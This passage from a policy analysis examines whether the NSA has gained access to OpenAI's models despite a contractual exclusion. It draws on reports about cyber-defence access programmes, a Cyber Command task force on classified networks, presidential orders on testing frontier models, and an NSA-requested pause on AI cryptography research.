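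These officials could afterwards apply for the model through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that vetted government applicants in the same way as commercial customers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that approved defenders get a model that refuses fewer requests for work such as finding software flaws or analysing malware. The safeguards still block requests to steal passwords or break into other people's systems.

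This programme is separate from the Pentagon contract, and OpenAI's March statements have different implications for it. Katrina Mulligan said that the intelligence agencies could not use the services under that agreement, which would not stop an NSA team from joining a different programme. The company's own update referred more broadly to "our services". Under that wording, OpenAI would have to turn down an application from the NSA or treat it as a request for a new agreement. There are no reports that the NSA applied.

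OpenAI also began briefing Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance, so that they could sign up for the model. The exclusion covers only the Pentagon's own agencies, so OpenAI could supply an allied intelligence service without breaking it. That service could then share whatever it learned with the NSA. OpenAI has continued to seek allied customers. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed AI agents in a November exercise with OpenAI's help.

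### The task force on top-secret networks

A joint project of the NSA and Cyber Command came closer to the work the exclusion was supposed to prevent. In April Anthropic released Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company restricted who could use it. General Joshua Rudd, who leads both organisations, then set up a task force on running commercial AI models on "high-side" systems, the most classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which summarises a Politico report, lists OpenAI and Google among the companies whose models Cyber Command wants to run. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, but most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center.

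This shows an intention to deploy such models, not that anyone has done so. According to the Politico passage that Gizmodo quotes, the task force will "study" how the Pentagon can safely deploy leading models. Cyber Command is also a combatant command, so OpenAI can probably serve it without breaking the exclusion. Cyber Command was already paying the company for training in March.

The task force is considering networks that belong to the NSA as well as to the rest of the Pentagon. If an OpenAI model ran on a network that the NSA shared with the rest of the Pentagon, the exclusion would depend on who had an account. An administrator could admit Cyber Command's planners and keep out the NSA's analysts, but nobody outside could check. Some people would also be hard to classify. Rudd, for example, heads both Cyber Command, which would be allowed to use the model, and the NSA, which would not.

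Cyber Command's plans could make the exclusion harder to enforce. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reports that Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's chief AI officer, said it was building systems that let operators switch between models regardless of who made them. The command wants to use AI partly to process large volumes of intelligence data. Someone would have to add a special rule to these systems to keep certain users away from OpenAI's models.

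### The June order and GPT-5.6

In June President Trump gave the NSA a formal role in assessing the most advanced AI models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* describes an executive order that tells national security agencies to create classified tests of AI hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which systems are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other government offices. Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order forbids officials from making this a compulsory licensing scheme.

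A related national security directive goes further by directing defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encourages them to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. The directive is presumably NSPM-11, the June memorandum that also threatens OpenAI's control over its safety stack.

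The executive order mainly concerns testing, which the NSA could do without breaking the exclusion as OpenAI probably meant it. The directive is a bigger challenge to the exclusion because it concerns routine use and deployment. An NSA official who wanted to comply with it would have good reason to ask OpenAI for the new agreement the company had said it would require. But the directive does not oblige OpenAI to agree, and no report shows that the NSA has asked.

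OpenAI soon agreed to give the government a preview of its latest models, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). It then released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners, all of whom Washington had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information summarised in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). OpenAI went along with this arrangement, which seems little different from a licence. The model became available to the public in July.

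These accounts refer to the government or the administration and don't identify the NSA as the reviewer. The NSA could easily have taken part, given its director's role under the order, but the review would still have counted as testing.

The administration broadened its demands in August. It told executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers that the government would review new models, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The reviewers would check that nobody could use the models to make biological weapons, or to break into classified American systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The NSA could carry out these checks, which concern what a model could do for an enemy, without using the model for its own intelligence work.

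### Kosiba's "access to all the models"

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, described much wider ambitions on 27 August. "We want access to all the models," he told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, adding that the agency would take advantage of it. This suggests he had more than safety tests in mind. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* also covered his remarks and reported that the NSA was rapidly increasing its purchases and development of AI to meet the executive order's requirements.

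Kosiba did not name any companies or say which models the NSA was using, nor did he say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One points out that "access" could cover several arrangements, from using a company's own service to testing the security of classified networks. So his remark does not show whether OpenAI's models were among those the agency already had, those it still wanted, or those it had seen only in tests.

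Kosiba did address the legal worry, saying that using these models would always require a human to "double-, triple-check" that the agency was complying with the law. Such checks would help guard against accidental violations by a model, but they would do less to satisfy OpenAI's critics, who mostly object to surveillance that is already legal under the government's reading of the law.

Less than two weeks later, the NSA's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts do "much faster" what now takes them days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Sifting the agency's data is close to the use that worried people in March. Any company's model that can search a large store of intercepted messages can find the Houston cousin's emails as easily as the Karachi engineer's.

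The NSA has used versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, despite that company's dispute with the Pentagon. According to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One, the agency has used it to test the defences of US military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If OpenAI supplied a model for testing and the NSA tried it on a foreign government's network, most people would call that intelligence work.

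The Mythos arrangement also weakens Brad Carson's argument that the Pentagon would not keep OpenAI's tools from the NSA during a war. The agency had another very capable model within weeks, so going without OpenAI's would have been less of a loss than he expected. However, the June directive's preference for several suppliers supports his argument.

### The cryptography contacts

The most direct contact on record between OpenAI and the NSA concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The NSA breaks other countries' codes and helps protect American ones, so a cryptographic weakness found by an AI company matters to both parts of its work.

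On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement saying that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They also said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They did not mention any use of their models by the NSA.

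They also did not mention a pause in their research, which several news organisations reported around that time. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Reuters then reported, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused such work at the NSA's request. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied.

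The NSA was also considering permanent rules, according to Reuters' two anonymous sources. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might get the first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman said on a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

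None of this is evidence that the NSA has deployed an OpenAI model. In the events the companies describe, OpenAI's researchers tested its models and reported what they found. The NSA could read a proof that a cipher is weak without using the model that produced it. The request to pause is even weaker evidence, because the agency was asking OpenAI to do less and would have had the same reasons to ask whether or not its analysts had access to an OpenAI model.

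The arrangement could become closer to a service if OpenAI's small team began running its models on ciphers that the NSA chose and giving the agency the answers. Even if no NSA employee used the models directly, OpenAI would be breaking codes for the agency, and it promised in its March statement that any services of that sort would require a new agreement. The reports describe coordination and a possible first look at results, but not the NSA choosing the problems.

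VandeHei also writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, NSA staff have probably run some companies' models themselves, though he describes only testing. He does not say whether OpenAI's models were among them, or whether the agency used its own computers or the companies'.

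### What the lack of a report can show

No one has reported the NSA using OpenAI's technology, but that doesn't settle whether the exclusion has held. Boaz Barak wrote in March that OpenAI would announce any change, and it has announced none, but secrecy rules could keep the company silent. Such arrangements sometimes leak, and reporters learned of the NSA's use of Mythos within weeks. But they missed OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command, which was unclassified, until Jack Poulson noticed it.

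The NSA might also be able to get OpenAI's products without any change to the classified contract. GPT-5.6 became available to federal customers in August through a version of ChatGPT's business service that meets the government's security standards for cloud software. In September, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, the company and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, agreed to waive the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month for eligible agencies and halve the price of usage. Tucker reported that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has its own approved OpenAI product for unclassified work. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it bars the NSA from any of these services. If the exclusion exists only in the classified contract, it may not apply to them.

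The NSA would not need OpenAI's permission to use some of its older models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. An NSA team could install one on a classified network without buying a service, signing an agreement or telling OpenAI.
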